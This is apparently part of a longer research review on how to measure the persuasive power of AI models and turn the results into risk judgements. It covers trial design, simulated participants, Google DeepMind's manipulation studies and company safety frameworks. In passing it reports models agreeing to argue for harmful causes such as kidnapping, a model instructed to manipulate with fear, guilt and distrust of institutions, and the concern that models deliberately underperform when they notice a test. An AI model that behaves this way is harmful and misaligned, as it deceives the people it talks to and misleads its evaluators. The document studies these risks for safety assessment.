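The colorectal trial would be hard to repeat on the same platform, because Sehgal and colleagues had run short of people who had never been screened. A second trial would have to reuse the same people, wait for new ones to join the panel, or move to another platform. The pool also shrinks when persuasion succeeds, because people who go on to have a test are no longer eligible.

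### What can change between rounds

Even two samples from the same platform can respond differently. Chen, Kalla and Le wanted to compare new models with a campaign advertisement opposing a higher minimum wage, but because of a technical fault, participants saw a blank page instead of the video. The researchers instead used an estimate of the advertisement's effect, 9.7 percentage points, from an earlier study that had also recruited on Prolific. The new participants were slightly younger, more often women and more supportive of lower tuition for undocumented immigrants. When the researchers reweighted the earlier results to match them, the estimate fell to 5.9 points.

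The AI models' average effect was 13.6 points, so the adjustment nearly doubled their lead over the advertisement, from 3.9 points to 7.7. The adjusted estimate has half the standard error of the original, which is surprising, since reweighting normally makes an estimate less precise.

Public knowledge of the topic can also change between trials. In the colorectal trial, the chatbot raised intention to take a stool test by about 19 points among the two-thirds of participants who had never discussed screening with a doctor and by 3 points among the rest, an average of roughly 14 points. If a national campaign cut the share who had never discussed screening to one-third and the two effects stayed the same, the average would be about 8 points, and an evaluator could wrongly conclude that the new model was less persuasive.

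People are also getting used to AI. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants first learned how language models work by playing the part of one in training. They then had 42% lower odds of being persuaded by an AI than a control group, though the result only just reached significance (*p* = 0.045). If it holds, measured persuasion could fall as the public learns more about AI, even if the models stay the same.

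The model behind an interface can change as well. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, tests how often models agree to argue for harmful things. Its update, *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026), found that the rate for Google's Gemini Pro models rose and fell sharply from one release to the next. For Gemini 3 Pro, switching from high to low reasoning raised the rate from about 25% to about 90%. An evaluator should therefore record the exact version, date and settings, since the name "Gemini 3 Pro" alone doesn't identify what participants talked to.

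### Reference arms and retained models

A control arm in every round removes some of these problems. If people have become more willing to have a stool test since the last round, the control arm's ratings will be higher too, and subtracting them removes the change. But comparing models across rounds is less precise than testing them side by side. With 218 people per arm and the colorectal trial's spread of 21.5 points, the difference between two models in the same round has a standard error of about 2.1 points. If each model has its own round and its own control, the difference between their effects contains the chance errors of four arms instead of two:

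21.5 × √(4/218) ≈ 2.9 points.

The smallest gap the evaluator could reliably detect rises from about 6 points to about 8. Getting the standard error back to 2.1 would take 1,744 people (436 in each of the four arms), compared with 436 in total for the side-by-side test.

A control arm also can't show whether people have become harder to persuade. To measure that, the evaluator needs a reference arm that gets the same material in every round, which could be the expert page. Suppose the page raises intentions by 8 points and the old model by 13 in the first round, and the page raises them by 4 points and the new model by 9 in the second. The new model looks 4 points weaker than the old one when each is compared with the control, but equally persuasive when each is compared with the page, because both lead the page by 5 points.

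A third interpretation is that people have become half as easy to persuade, as the page's result suggests. In that case, the new model would have had an effect of 18 points in the first round, which makes it the better of the two. The reference arm shows that something has changed, but correcting for the change requires assuming either that it takes a fixed number of points off every effect or that it shrinks every effect by the same proportion.

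Testing the old model again alongside the new one avoids the assumption that results from separate trials are comparable, because both models are tested on the same kind of people at the same time. This isn't always possible, since companies retire old models, but anyone can keep a copy of an open model. An evaluator can still show people the pamphlets that a retired model wrote, but can't run new conversations with it.

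Keeping one old model in the trials for many rounds is better than comparing each model only with its predecessor. If each model is tested only against its predecessor, comparing the fifth with the first means adding four separate differences, which raises the standard error to about 4 points. If both were tested alongside the same old model, the standard error stays at about 3 points, however many rounds separate them.

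### Seven models and two political questions

The benchmark by Chen, Kalla and Le is close to a repeated trial. It had 19,145 participants, 12,988 in August 2025 and 6,157 in November. Both rounds used the same two American policy questions: whether to raise the federal minimum wage from $7.25 to $15 an hour, and whether undocumented immigrants should pay the lower tuition. In the first round, the AI always argued against the wage increase and for the lower tuition. Most people in the control arm watched an unrelated video.

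The figures below are the percentage points that each persuader added to the share of people on its side in the first round, with standard errors in brackets.

| Persuader | Lower tuition | Minimum wage |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4 (1.4) | 15.9 (1.2) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.9 (1.3) | 14.1 (1.2) |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.0 (1.3) | 11.7 (1.1) |
| Grok 4 | 18.8 (1.3) | 12.7 (1.1) |
| Campaign advertisement | 13.5 (1.3) | 5.9 (0.8) |

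Every model was more persuasive than the video advertisements. But the videos lasted less than a minute, while the models typically wrote about 600 words over seven turns, so the extra time and material may explain some of their lead.

The researchers rank Claude first and Grok last. Claude led Grok by 3.6 points on tuition and 3.2 on the minimum wage, with standard errors of about 1.5 and 1.3 points, estimated roughly from the group sizes. Together, these gaps are good evidence that Claude was more persuasive than Grok on these questions. The order of the other models is much less certain. GPT-4.1 was 0.2 points ahead of Grok on tuition and 1.0 behind on the minimum wage. Grok came last on both questions only when the researchers used the full five-point scale instead of counting supporters.

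By November, the researchers had replaced three of the four models with newer versions and kept only Grok 4. Each participant now heard the side they disagreed with. The results below combine both questions and both sides.

| Model | Both prompts | Plain prompt | Information prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.7 (5.1) | 17.4 (5.4) | 20.3 (5.2) |
| GPT-5 | 15.6 (2.9) | 20.4 (4.0) | 11.0 (2.9) |
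| Gemini 3 | 14.7 (4.2) | 15.9 (4.7) | 13.6 (3.7) |
| Grok 4 | 11.8 (3.0) | 10.4 (2.3) | 13.7 (4.0) |

Claude again came first and Grok last, but the gaps are small compared with the standard errors. Claude's overall lead over GPT-5, for example, is 3.1 points. The standard errors are large because each model's effect varied widely across the four combinations of question and side. Claude's effect ranged from 7.1 points when it argued against the lower tuition to 31.4 when it argued for it.

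Much of that variation affected all the models alike, so it is fairer to compare them one combination at a time. Claude beat Grok in all four, by 2.2, 12.3, 6.0 and 6.8 points. The average gap of 6.8 points has a standard error of roughly 1.3, so the lead is clear on these questions. But if we treat the four combinations as a sample of political questions in general, the standard error rises to about 2.1 and, with so few combinations, the 95% interval runs from about 0 to 13 points. Even this interval is too narrow, because two sides of the same question are not really separate topics.

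Claude's lead over GPT-5 is weaker still. Most of it comes from the arguments for lower tuition, and GPT-5 did better than Claude when arguing against lower tuition. On the full five-point scale, the two models were almost level, at 0.58 and 0.56 points.

Grok 4 was the only model tested in both rounds. When it argued for lower tuition, its effect was 18.8 points in the first round and 19.1 in the second. When it argued against the wage increase, its effect was 12.7 points and then 10.2. These results are similar, but changes in the design could easily hide a real difference in how persuadable people were. The first round included people who already agreed with Grok and had little room to move. The second excluded them and made everyone choose a side at the start.

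The researchers left the advertisements out of the second round because the earlier models had already outperformed them. That was reasonable for comparing AI with campaigns, but it removed a reference arm from the trial.

### A prompt that helped Claude and hurt GPT

In both rounds, about half the conversations used a plain instruction to persuade, and the rest used the information prompt that had worked best in the Levers study. The information prompt raised Claude's and Grok's effects both times, by less than a point in August and by about 3 points in November. It raised Gemini's effect slightly in August and lowered it slightly in November. But it lowered GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 points to 12.7, and GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0, which moved GPT-5 from the most persuasive of the four models to the least.

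Between the rounds, the measured effect of OpenAI's models fell from 12.7 points to 11.0 with the information prompt but rose from 17.1 to 20.4 with the plain prompt. The change in design makes the exact figures unreliable, but they show how a fixed prompt can make progress look like decline. This is another reason to also test each model with the prompt that works best for it.

To look for an explanation, the researchers had GPT-5.2 rate 4,790 conversations for ten strategies. With the plain prompt, GPT-5 was unusually likely to suggest a concrete action, such as calling a state representative. People's opinions moved further in conversations with more of these suggestions, while citing sources and numbers made almost no difference. But a chatbot may suggest calling a representative because the person has already changed their mind, so the ratings can't show that the suggestions persuaded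 anyone.

### One topic is not a capability

In the colorectal trial, GPT-4.1's pamphlets were more persuasive than the expert page about the stool test but not about colonoscopy. If Sehgal and colleagues had asked only about colonoscopy, they would have found no sign of this advantage.

Rankings of models may not carry over between topics either. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 people to choose an e-book using either a search engine or a chatbot that ran on one of five models. A fifth of the books were secretly sponsored. Of the people who used the search engine, 22.4% chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% of those whose chatbot was instructed to promote sponsored books.

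Salvi and colleagues found no significant differences between the models, which included versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini. But each model had only about 80 participants in each condition, so the study could reliably detect only gaps of about 20 percentage points or more. The models may well have differed by as much as they did in the political benchmark.

To measure a general capability, an evaluator has to sample topics as well as people. Suppose that two models run side by side and that the true gap between them varies across topics with a standard deviation of τ. With *k* topics and *N* people per model in total, the standard error of the average gap is

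√(τ²/*k* + 2 × 21.5²/*N*).

If τ is 3 points and each model has 1,800 participants, the result depends heavily on how many topics they share.

| Topics | People per model on each topic | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,800 | 3.1 points |
| 2 | 900 | 2.2 points |
| 10 | 180 | 1.2 points |
| 30 | 60 | 0.9 points |

With a single topic, the standard error can't fall below 3 points however many people take part. Spreading the same people over ten topics requires little more than preparing the material.

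The evaluator should first write down the kind of topic the result is meant to cover, such as preventive health decisions that an adult can make within a year. The topics should then be drawn at random from a long list of that kind, so that nobody can choose ones that suit a particular model. Participants should be assigned to topics at random too. In the analysis, a random-effects model treats the chosen topics as a sample from the longer list and widens the interval to account for that sampling. Chen, Kalla and Le switched to this kind of analysis for their second round, although they had pre-registered a simpler one.

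It makes sense to keep some topics from round to round and replace others. Repeated topics make rounds easier to compare, but public opinion on them can shift, and developers may train their models on them once the results are public. New topics avoid these problems, but the results then depend partly on which topics happen to be chosen. Existing trials vary greatly in how many topics they use. The Levers study used 707 political positions, while the first experiment in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* used ten.

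### Why separate studies do not form a ranking

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* shows why ranking models by collecting results from existing trials doesn't work, even though it would be much cheaper than running new ones. It covers seven studies that compared models with human persuaders, with 17,422 participants and 12 separate effects. On average, models and humans were about equally persuasive, with a difference of 0.02 standard deviations (95% interval −0.05 to 0.09). But the results varied much more than chance would explain. By the usual measure, about 76% of the variation reflected real differences between the studies.

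The researchers found no significant differences between model families before adjusting for other factors. After they adjusted for the subject and for whether people had a conversation or read a single message, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 were more persuasive relative to humans than GPT-4, by 0.22 standard deviations, and Claude 3 models were less persuasive than GPT-4, by 0.24. Taken literally, this would mean that the oldest models were the best persuaders.

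The 12 effects are far too few to support that conclusion. They cover only seven combinations of model family, format and subject, and the researchers estimated six coefficients from them. All the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 studies used single messages and all the Claude studies used conversations, so only GPT-4 was tested in both formats. The apparent advantage of GPT-3 over GPT-4 comes mainly from the health studies. Those with GPT-3 measured how effective readers thought vaccine messages were, while those with GPT-4 measured policy support and intentions after people had read a story.

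The human opponents differed as well. Claude 3.5 Sonnet faced people who earned bonuses for persuading, while other models faced propaganda articles or campaign advertisements, so a newer model can look worse than an older one because it had a better opponent. The researchers treat their combined analysis as exploratory and warn that it may fit noise. More studies would help show which formats and subjects favour AI, but ranking models requires trials in which they face the same people, topics and comparators.

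### Can human trials keep pace?

A trial with human participants can be fairly quick. Sehgal and colleagues released the first version of their paper just over seven weeks after filing their plan. Money isn't the main obstacle for a large developer either. At an invented price of $5 per participant, six arms of 1,800 people each would cost $54,000.

But models change quickly too. In the roughly three months between the two rounds of the political benchmark, three of the four companies released models that the researchers thought important enough to test. Claude Opus 4.5 appeared in late November, too late for the second round, and the paper came out the following March. A six-week follow-up and the recruitment of strong human opponents, for example through a three-week tournament, add to the delay.

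A developer could run a short trial with immediate ratings before each major release and publish the follow-up results later. But it could not do this for every minor update or change of settings, so researchers have looked for faster substitutes.

### Simulated participants

One substitute is to have language models play the participants. The best evidence for this comes from *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, in which Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 answer as representative samples of Americans in 70 survey experiments, then compared the simulated effects with the real ones. The correlation was 0.85, and the predictions were at least as accurate as those of human forecasters. According to *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025), the correlation was similarly high for unpublished experiments that could not have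 been in GPT-4's training data, but low for field experiments.

Even a correlation as high as 0.85 across many different experiments doesn't show that simulations can rank models by persuasiveness. If the true effects in a set of experiments have a standard deviation of 6 points, predictions with that correlation still miss by about 3 points on average, even after the best possible rescaling. That is roughly the gap between Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Telling a strong treatment from a useless one is also much easier than telling two persuasive models apart.

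Later studies give more reasons for caution. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) used three language models to simulate a climate experiment with 59,508 participants in 62 countries. The models predicted individual answers almost as well as ordinary regressions fitted to human data, but their estimates of the treatment effects were off by about 9 points, twice the regressions' error. When Li and Ji chose the prompt that made the simulated answers most realistic, the estimated effects became less accurate in eight of nine tests.

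The errors were largest for behaviour. Beliefs about climate change were only weakly correlated with action among the real participants (0.11), but the correlation was 0.39 in GPT-4o-mini's simulations. So a simulated trial could miss the gap between what people say and what they do, which is one of the main things an evaluator needs to measure. The three models were small and dated, so newer ones may do better.

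Newer models still struggle to judge what people find convincing, which is the task most relevant here. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) had 391 British adults read Reddit comments on three topics and report their views before and after. Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, then simulated each person. The simulated people changed their minds more often than the real ones, but by smaller amounts, and the models failed to predict which comments people would find convincing. The participants also disagreed with each other about the comments, so there may have been little shared ranking to predict.

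Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, gave eight models 3,016 pairs of real replies from the Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. In each pair, one reply had changed the original poster's view and the other had not. Agreement between the models' judgements and the posters' was between 0.08 and 0.18, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of the disagreement must be noise, since each label reflects one person's reaction. But the models' judgements matched each other considerably more than they matched humans', and the models tended to pick replies that stayed close to the original post, whereas people preferred new material. A simulated audience could therefore favour whichever model writes in a way that other models rate highly, and adding more simulated judges wouldn't correct this.

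Some evidence points the other way. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), simulated people's beliefs at the end of a conversation were about as close to a real person's as those of another real person who had started with similar beliefs. But this tests whether simulated answers are realistic, and Li and Ji's results show that simulations can give realistic answers while estimating treatment effects inaccurately.

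Simulations can also produce differences where people show none. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) reports that, depending on the model, simulations gave significant results for up to 83% of effects that were not significant in human samples. Hoq and Weninger (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, found that models got the direction of several effects right but varied in their estimates of the size, so changing the simulator between rounds could change the result.

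For now, simulated participants are most useful for preparing a human trial, where they can help an evaluator discard weak prompts or spot confusing questions. They measure how one model reacts to another. An evaluator who wants to use them for more than preparation should check them against human results in every round, because a simulator that predicts human responses to today's models may fail on a more persuasive one.

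### Testing whether a model will try

FAR.AI's test measures whether a model tries to persuade, not whether it succeeds, so it doesn't depend on simulating a change of mind. In *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) told models to persuade a user of 600 statements, from "cake is better than pie" to encouragement to kidnap people for ransom. A language model played the user, and another judged whether each message was an attempt to persuade. The researchers argue that human trials on such topics are expensive and often unethical, and that simulated ones are unreliable.

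In August 2025, even Claude 4 Opus, a cautious model, tried to persuade in about 30% of cases on the most harmful topics. In the February 2026 update, the rate was below 10% for GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request, while the older Gemini 2.5 Pro complied with 35%. When the researchers removed two sentences from the prompt, including one that described the exchange as a research study, Gemini 3 Pro still complied with 75% of requests on these topics.

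These rates measure propensity and can't be used as a measure of capability. Anthropic's models were the most persuasive in the political benchmark and among the least willing to argue for serious harm. A low rate also offers limited protection against a determined user. Kowal and colleagues found that GPT-4o refused 10% to 40% of requests on the most harmful topics, but almost none after they retrained it on harmful examples.

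The test's great advantage is speed. It needs no participants, so a developer can run it on every release and at every reasoning setting. It can also cover subjects that no ethics board would approve for a human trial. But it can't distinguish between models that all agree to persuade. In the second round of the political benchmark, the researchers recorded only one refusal, by Claude, and needed thousands of people to measure how persuasive the models were.

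## From a trial result to a judgement about risk

A persuasion trial measures how far a model shifts people's answers or actions. Before releasing the model, its developer also has to judge whether the release would make severe harm more likely, and the trial provides only part of the evidence for that judgement.

### From an average effect to severe harm

The extra harm that someone could do with a persuasive model is roughly

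people contacted × share who engage × rise in the chance of a harmful act × harm per act.

A trial estimates how much persuasion raises the chance that someone takes a particular action, usually a harmless one. Judging risk also requires other numbers, which have to come from elsewhere and can matter more.

In an invented example, a fraud ring contacts ten million people and one million reply. With the ring's old scripts, 0.5% of those who reply send money. With a language model, 0.7% do. Each victim loses $5,000. The model therefore adds 2,000 victims and $10 million in losses, yet a trial would need more than 23,000 people per arm to detect such a small rise reliably.

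The ring could do more harm with a model even if the model is no more persuasive than the ring's own staff, because the model can hold a million conversations at once. A trial that compares one conversation with another can't detect this effect of scale.

Averages can also hide a small group at high risk. If a model raised the chance of sending money by 40 percentage points among the loneliest 2% of people and had no effect on anyone else, the average effect would be 0.8 points. Most trials would miss it, and an online panel might contain few such people. But a model with a large effect in a trial may do little harm if hardly anyone would choose to talk to it, or if banks block the payments.

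### Does success with screening carry over to harmful persuasion?

In the colorectal trial, the facts, the expert advice and the reader's own interest all supported the message. A model's argument for something harmful has fewer true facts to support it, and its readers have more reason to resist it and may hear the opposite from a doctor, a bank or a relative.

But people aren't always harder to persuade when a request is harmful. A stool test is unpleasant and its benefit is distant, while a fraudster can offer quick money or affection. The Levers study also suggested that false claims may persuade people about as well as true ones.

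The quiz study offers the most direct comparison, because a wrong answer could cost people a bonus and so was against their interest. When Claude argued for the right answer, it removed 41% of the errors that people made without help. When it argued for the wrong answer, people lost 22% of the answers they would otherwise have got right. By this measure, Claude was about twice as effective when arguing for the right answer, but it was still quite effective when arguing for the wrong one.

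Claude was better than the human persuaders at moving people both towards right answers and towards wrong ones, though its lead is less certain for right answers. This is some evidence that a good persuader for the truth is also a good persuader against it. The evidence comes from trivia and short-term forecasts, on which many people had no firm view, so it may not apply to decisions about savings or medicine.

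The size of an effect carries over less well. In the political benchmark, a single model's effect varied more than fourfold depending on the question and the side it argued for. A strong result with screening messages is therefore a good reason to test the same model on harmful persuasion, but a weak result is little evidence that its harmful persuasion would also be weak.

### Google DeepMind's test of manipulation

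Akbulut and colleagues came closer to testing harmful persuasion in their nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro. They studied three topics in each of Britain, the United States and India, and assigned about a third of the participants to each of three arms. People in the two AI arms exchanged at least five rounds of messages with the model, which was instructed either to manipulate them or not to deceive them. People in the control arm were given information cards, which also argued for one side.

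In the policy studies, participants considered a national question, such as whether India should replace its farm subsidies with a yearly cash payment. In the finance studies, they divided an imaginary sum, $1,000 in the American version, between a steady fund and a riskier one. In the health studies, they chose between two food supplements, one more effective but with a greater risk of side effects.

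People rated their view or preference, or divided the money, before and after the persuasion attempt. The researchers counted a view as strengthened if someone who was neutral or already on the persuader's side moved at least halfway to the extreme. They counted it as reversed if someone on the other side crossed the midpoint.

Participants then made choices that seemed to involve real money. They could donate part of a bonus to a campaign group, stake a bonus on their investment strategy, or give up part of a bonus for a trial of the supplement. The table shows the share of participants with each outcome, calculated from the published counts.

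| Outcome | Cards | AI told not to deceive | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: view strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: view reversed | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: view strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance: view reversed | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: staked the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: view strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |
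| Health: view reversed | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

Both versions of the model changed views about policy and finance significantly more often than the cards did. They had a much smaller effect on what people did with their money, and only the finance result was statistically significant. The researchers also asked people to take a step that cost nothing. The AI made people more willing to sign a petition about the policy (about 40%, compared with 34% after the cards) but made no clear difference to whether they asked to speak to a financial or health adviser.

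### Do manipulative tactics work?

In the policy studies, the version told to manipulate used manipulative tactics more than three times as often as the other version, yet the two had almost the same effect.

This result covers only the policy conversations, because Akbulut and colleagues had checked their AI judge only on that subject and so counted tactics only there. The instruction to manipulate made its largest differences in health, where it raised the share of reversed views from 41% to 55%, and in finance, where it raised the share of strengthened views from 42% to 49%. Nobody knows how many more tactics the model used in those conversations, and more tactics may well have gone with more success there.

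The counts are rough. The AI judge agreed with experts on about 95% of clear examples. Its accuracy was only 57% on a second set, in which two people labelled each response and many cases were deliberately borderline. That isn't the judge's overall accuracy, but it shows how hard it is to tell an honest warning from an appeal to fear.

People changed their views less often in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more often where it blamed another group or cast doubt on institutions and other sources of information. But the researchers didn't assign the tactics at random, so these differences may not show which tactics work better. A model may appeal to guilt because someone is already resisting, which would make guilt look ineffective even if it helped.

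Outcomes differed between at least two of the three countries on every measure, and participants in India stood out most. They were more likely to commit themselves to an action or give up money in the policy and health studies, although their views strengthened less often. These comparisons pooled the arms, so they don't show whether the AI's advantage over the cards also differed by country. Even so, an evaluator who tested only British adults would have little basis for a claim about India.

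### Why was the effect weakest in health?

The model did worst relative to the cards in health, and the version told not to deceive was significantly worse than the cards at strengthening views. Akbulut and colleagues suggest several reasons, each with different implications for safety.

One explanation is that the health cards were unusually persuasive. They presented their arguments as reviews from a focus group, while the finance cards gave analysts' opinions and the policy cards summarised search results. The raw figures support this explanation. When told to manipulate, the model strengthened 59% of views in health and 49% in finance. Its effect looks weak in health because 58% of people who read the health cards also became surer of their view, compared with 17% of those who read the finance cards.

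The cards were an active comparator, and the studies had no arm with neutral material, so we can't tell whether the reviews were very persuasive or whether people's opinions of an unfamiliar supplement shift easily after reading anything at all.

The strength of the cards can't explain why the two versions of the model differed, since both faced the same cards. The conversations may have been dull. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the knowledge of the version told not to deceive at 2.8 in health, compared with 4.3 in the policy studies, and found it more repetitive. The version told to manipulate scored 3.3 for knowledge in health. People gave these ratings after the conversations, so they may also have marked the model down because it hadn't convinced them.

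The model's safeguards may have caused the dullness. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that its training to be careful about health made it stick closely to the information in its instructions. If so, someone who removed the safeguards would have a model that is more persuasive about health than the released one. Testing a version without safeguards, and adding an arm with neutral material, would help to separate these explanations.

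None of the three explanations implies that people are hard to manipulate about their health. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), a summary for Google DeepMind, reports that the AI was least effective on health topics. That is correct for these comparisons, but a developer shouldn't treat it as evidence that health is a safe subject.

### What research ethics rules out

Akbulut and colleagues say that deliberately causing real harm to participants would be indefensible. They invented the funds, the supplements and the campaign groups, and nobody's bonus was really invested. At the end, participants watched a video and read a text that explained the deception, then had to pass a comprehension quiz. A committee within Google DeepMind, chaired by independent academics, oversaw the work.

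These precautions protect people, but they also change what the studies measure. People have no existing loyalty to an invented supplement, so their views about it may be easier to change than views about a real medicine. In the policy studies, participants couldn't leave the browser window, which stopped them from discovering that the campaign groups didn't exist. It also stopped them from looking things up, which is an ordinary defence against manipulation.

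Other precautions could make the model look weaker than it is. The researchers also ran conversations with simulated users, partly so they could prompt the model to behave more aggressively than would be acceptable with real people. The results with real people therefore don't show the most that Gemini 3 Pro could do. In the simulated conversations, the version told to manipulate used manipulative tactics in 64.5% of responses, about twice its rate with real people.

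Debriefing also makes it hard to measure how long manipulation lasts. If researchers correct a false belief straight away, they can't find out whether it would have lasted six weeks, but waiting leaves people believing something false for that time, and they may act on it. Researchers running a screening trial don't face this choice, because leaving someone with an accurate reason to have a test does them no harm.

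A more basic limitation is that none of the options was clearly harmful. The steady fund and the risky fund each suit some people, and so do both supplements. A model sometimes used manipulative tactics when it moved someone from one option to the other, but the switch didn't necessarily make that person worse off.

Researchers could add a small, reversible loss to a trial. For example, they could offer participants two savings plans, one that pays $3.00 after fees and one that pays $2.40, and have the model argue for the worse plan. At the end, everyone would learn the truth and receive the full $3.00. Choosing the worse plan would be a mistake by the participant's own standards, so the trial would measure whether the model can persuade people to act against their own interests. It still couldn't show whether the model could talk people out of their life savings, because they would presumably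 be more careful with those.

King writes that Google DeepMind is exploring ethical ways to test persuasion on higher-stakes subjects, such as deeply held personal beliefs. Results from such tests would be more relevant to severe harm, but debriefing participants might not be enough to restore a belief that matters to them.

### How far opinions move, and whether they should

A large effect isn't necessarily bad. If a model explains a complicated policy well, many people may change their minds for good reasons. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes a way to measure whether a model's influence is desirable, separately from how large it is.

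Their standard is the deliberative poll, in which organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing material, have them discuss the issues in small groups and question competing experts, and then survey them again. Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals from four such polls in the United States, on subjects including taxes, voting, climate and the behaviour of chatbots. They had 4,088 Americans each talk with one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3.1. Three-quarters discussed one of these subjects and the rest discussed travel. The researchers didn't tell the models to persuade anyone.

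The proposals that gained support after people talked with a model tended to be the ones that had gained support in the deliberative polls. The association was significant for both the political questions (*p* = 0.02) and the questions about chatbots (*p* = 0.01). It didn't appear among people who had talked about travel, so it came from discussing the issues and not just from using a chatbot.

The size of an opinion shift and its desirability need to be measured separately. In an invented example, two models both shift average opinion by one point on each of ten proposals. The first shifts it in the same direction as the deliberative poll on nine of them, and the second on only one. The models would get the same score in a persuasion trial but very different scores on DeliberationBench.

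The six models had similar effects on opinions, and Hewitt and colleagues found no significant differences between them after allowing for the number of tests. People liked some models much more than others, however. GPT-5 scored lower than the rest on most ratings, such as how accurate and enjyoable its answers seemed, but it affected opinions about as much.

The AI conversations reproduced only some of the effects of deliberation. In the original polls, the gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points on a 0-to-10 scale, but it was almost unchanged after the AI conversations. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that models may be more likely than a political opponent to tell people what they want to hear, though they didn't test this.

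Agreement with a deliberative poll also can't show that a model persuaded people honestly, because a model that used invented statistics to push people in the same direction as the poll would still score well. Hewitt and colleagues accept that the mechanisms may differ and that a model could be right where a poll was wrong. They advise developers not to train models to match the polls.

For cancer screening, expert guidelines could serve as the standard instead of the poll. By that standard, GPT-4.1's influence was only partly desirable, because it raised intentions to be screened but seems to have favoured the stool test, which the Task Force does not favour.

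DeliberationBench is most useful for monitoring what models do in everyday conversations. It provides little evidence about misuse, because a model that informs people fairly by default may still be very good at misleading them when someone asks it to persuade them.

### How Google uses the results

Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September of that year. The company calls such thresholds critical capability levels. A model reaches this one if it could change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". In version 3.1 of the framework, from April 2026, Google says that "additional" means compared with a world without generative AI, and that the manipulation threshold may still change substantially.

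Google also sets a lower alert threshold, meant to give warning before a model reaches the critical level. If a model passes this threshold, experts examine it more closely and the company plans a response, which may involve adding safeguards, or raising the threshold if Google judges that the model is still far from dangerous. If the model reaches the critical level, Google has to make a documented case that the remaining risk is acceptable before releasing the model to the public.

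Google may consider what other companies' models can do, since one more persuasive model adds less risk if several are already available. This reasoning makes sense for a single release, but if every company follows it, persuasive models could become steadily more common without any company finding that its own release made much difference.

Version 3.1 also introduced lower "tracked" levels for harm that is significant but not severe. These cover weapons and risks from AI research and misaligned models, but not manipulation. A model that helped fraudsters cheat thousands of people might therefore fall below every level Google has defined for manipulation.

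Gemini 3 Pro was the first model that Google tested against the manipulation threshold in a published report. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a study of 610 British adults, of whom 421 talked with a model told to persuade them and 189 read cards. Gemini 3 Pro changed beliefs and behaviour more than the cards did on most measures. It also used manipulative tactics more often than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, but was not significantly more effective. Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the critical level and was not near the alert threshold.

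The comparison between the two models is weak evidence that they were equally persuasive, because Gemini 3 Pro could have been noticeably more persuasive without the study detecting it. According to the published figures, at most 421 people talked with each model. Even with that many, the study could reliably detect only a gap of about 10 percentage points or more in an outcome such as signing a petition. For reversed or strengthened views, which each apply to only about half the participants, the gap would have to be about 14 points.

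Three months later, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reported that the largest odds ratio for changing beliefs was 3.6, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro and below the alert threshold. Without the share of people who changed their beliefs after reading the cards, that ratio doesn't show how many more people the model persuaded.

Gemini 3 Pro reached a higher odds ratio than this, 4.76 for strengthened views in finance, in the nine studies that Akbulut and colleagues published in March 2026. The earlier figure apparently came from policy questions. Weak finance cards helped to produce the higher one, so it doesn't mean that the model was more dangerous than Google DeepMind had thought. A company could stay below a fixed odds ratio, or go above it, just by changing the subject or the cards.

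Not every model gets its own assessment. According to the *Gemini 3.5 Audio Model Card*, Google DeepMind relied on its evaluation of Gemini 3.1 Pro to assess a live translation model, because Gemini 3.1 Pro was more capable overall. That is probably reasonable for a translation model, but it would be less convincing for a spoken assistant, because Akbulut and colleagues tested only text, and a voice may persuade people in ways that text doesn't.

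A model might also persuade less well if it recognised that it was in a study. The weapons risk assessment in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has a section on whether the model noticed tests and deliberately did worse. Persuasion trials need a similar check, particularly if the model's instructions describe the conversation as research.

### OpenAI and the European Union

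OpenAI has moved in the opposite direction. Under its first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, it tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons and autonomous models. In April 2025 it removed persuasion from the tracked categories. The revised framework concentrates on risks that could cause severe harm suddenly or irreversibly. OpenAI said it would address persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

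A reasonable argument for this is that harm from persuasion depends heavily on who uses a model and how many people they reach, and a company can see some of that in its own products. Google makes a related argument that the harm would develop fairly slowly and society could defend itself, so it recommends only moderate security for models that reach its manipulation threshold. But investigations find misuse after it has begun, and they can't cover a stolen model or one that anyone can download. Without regular trials, a company may also fail to notice that a new model is much more persuasive than the last.

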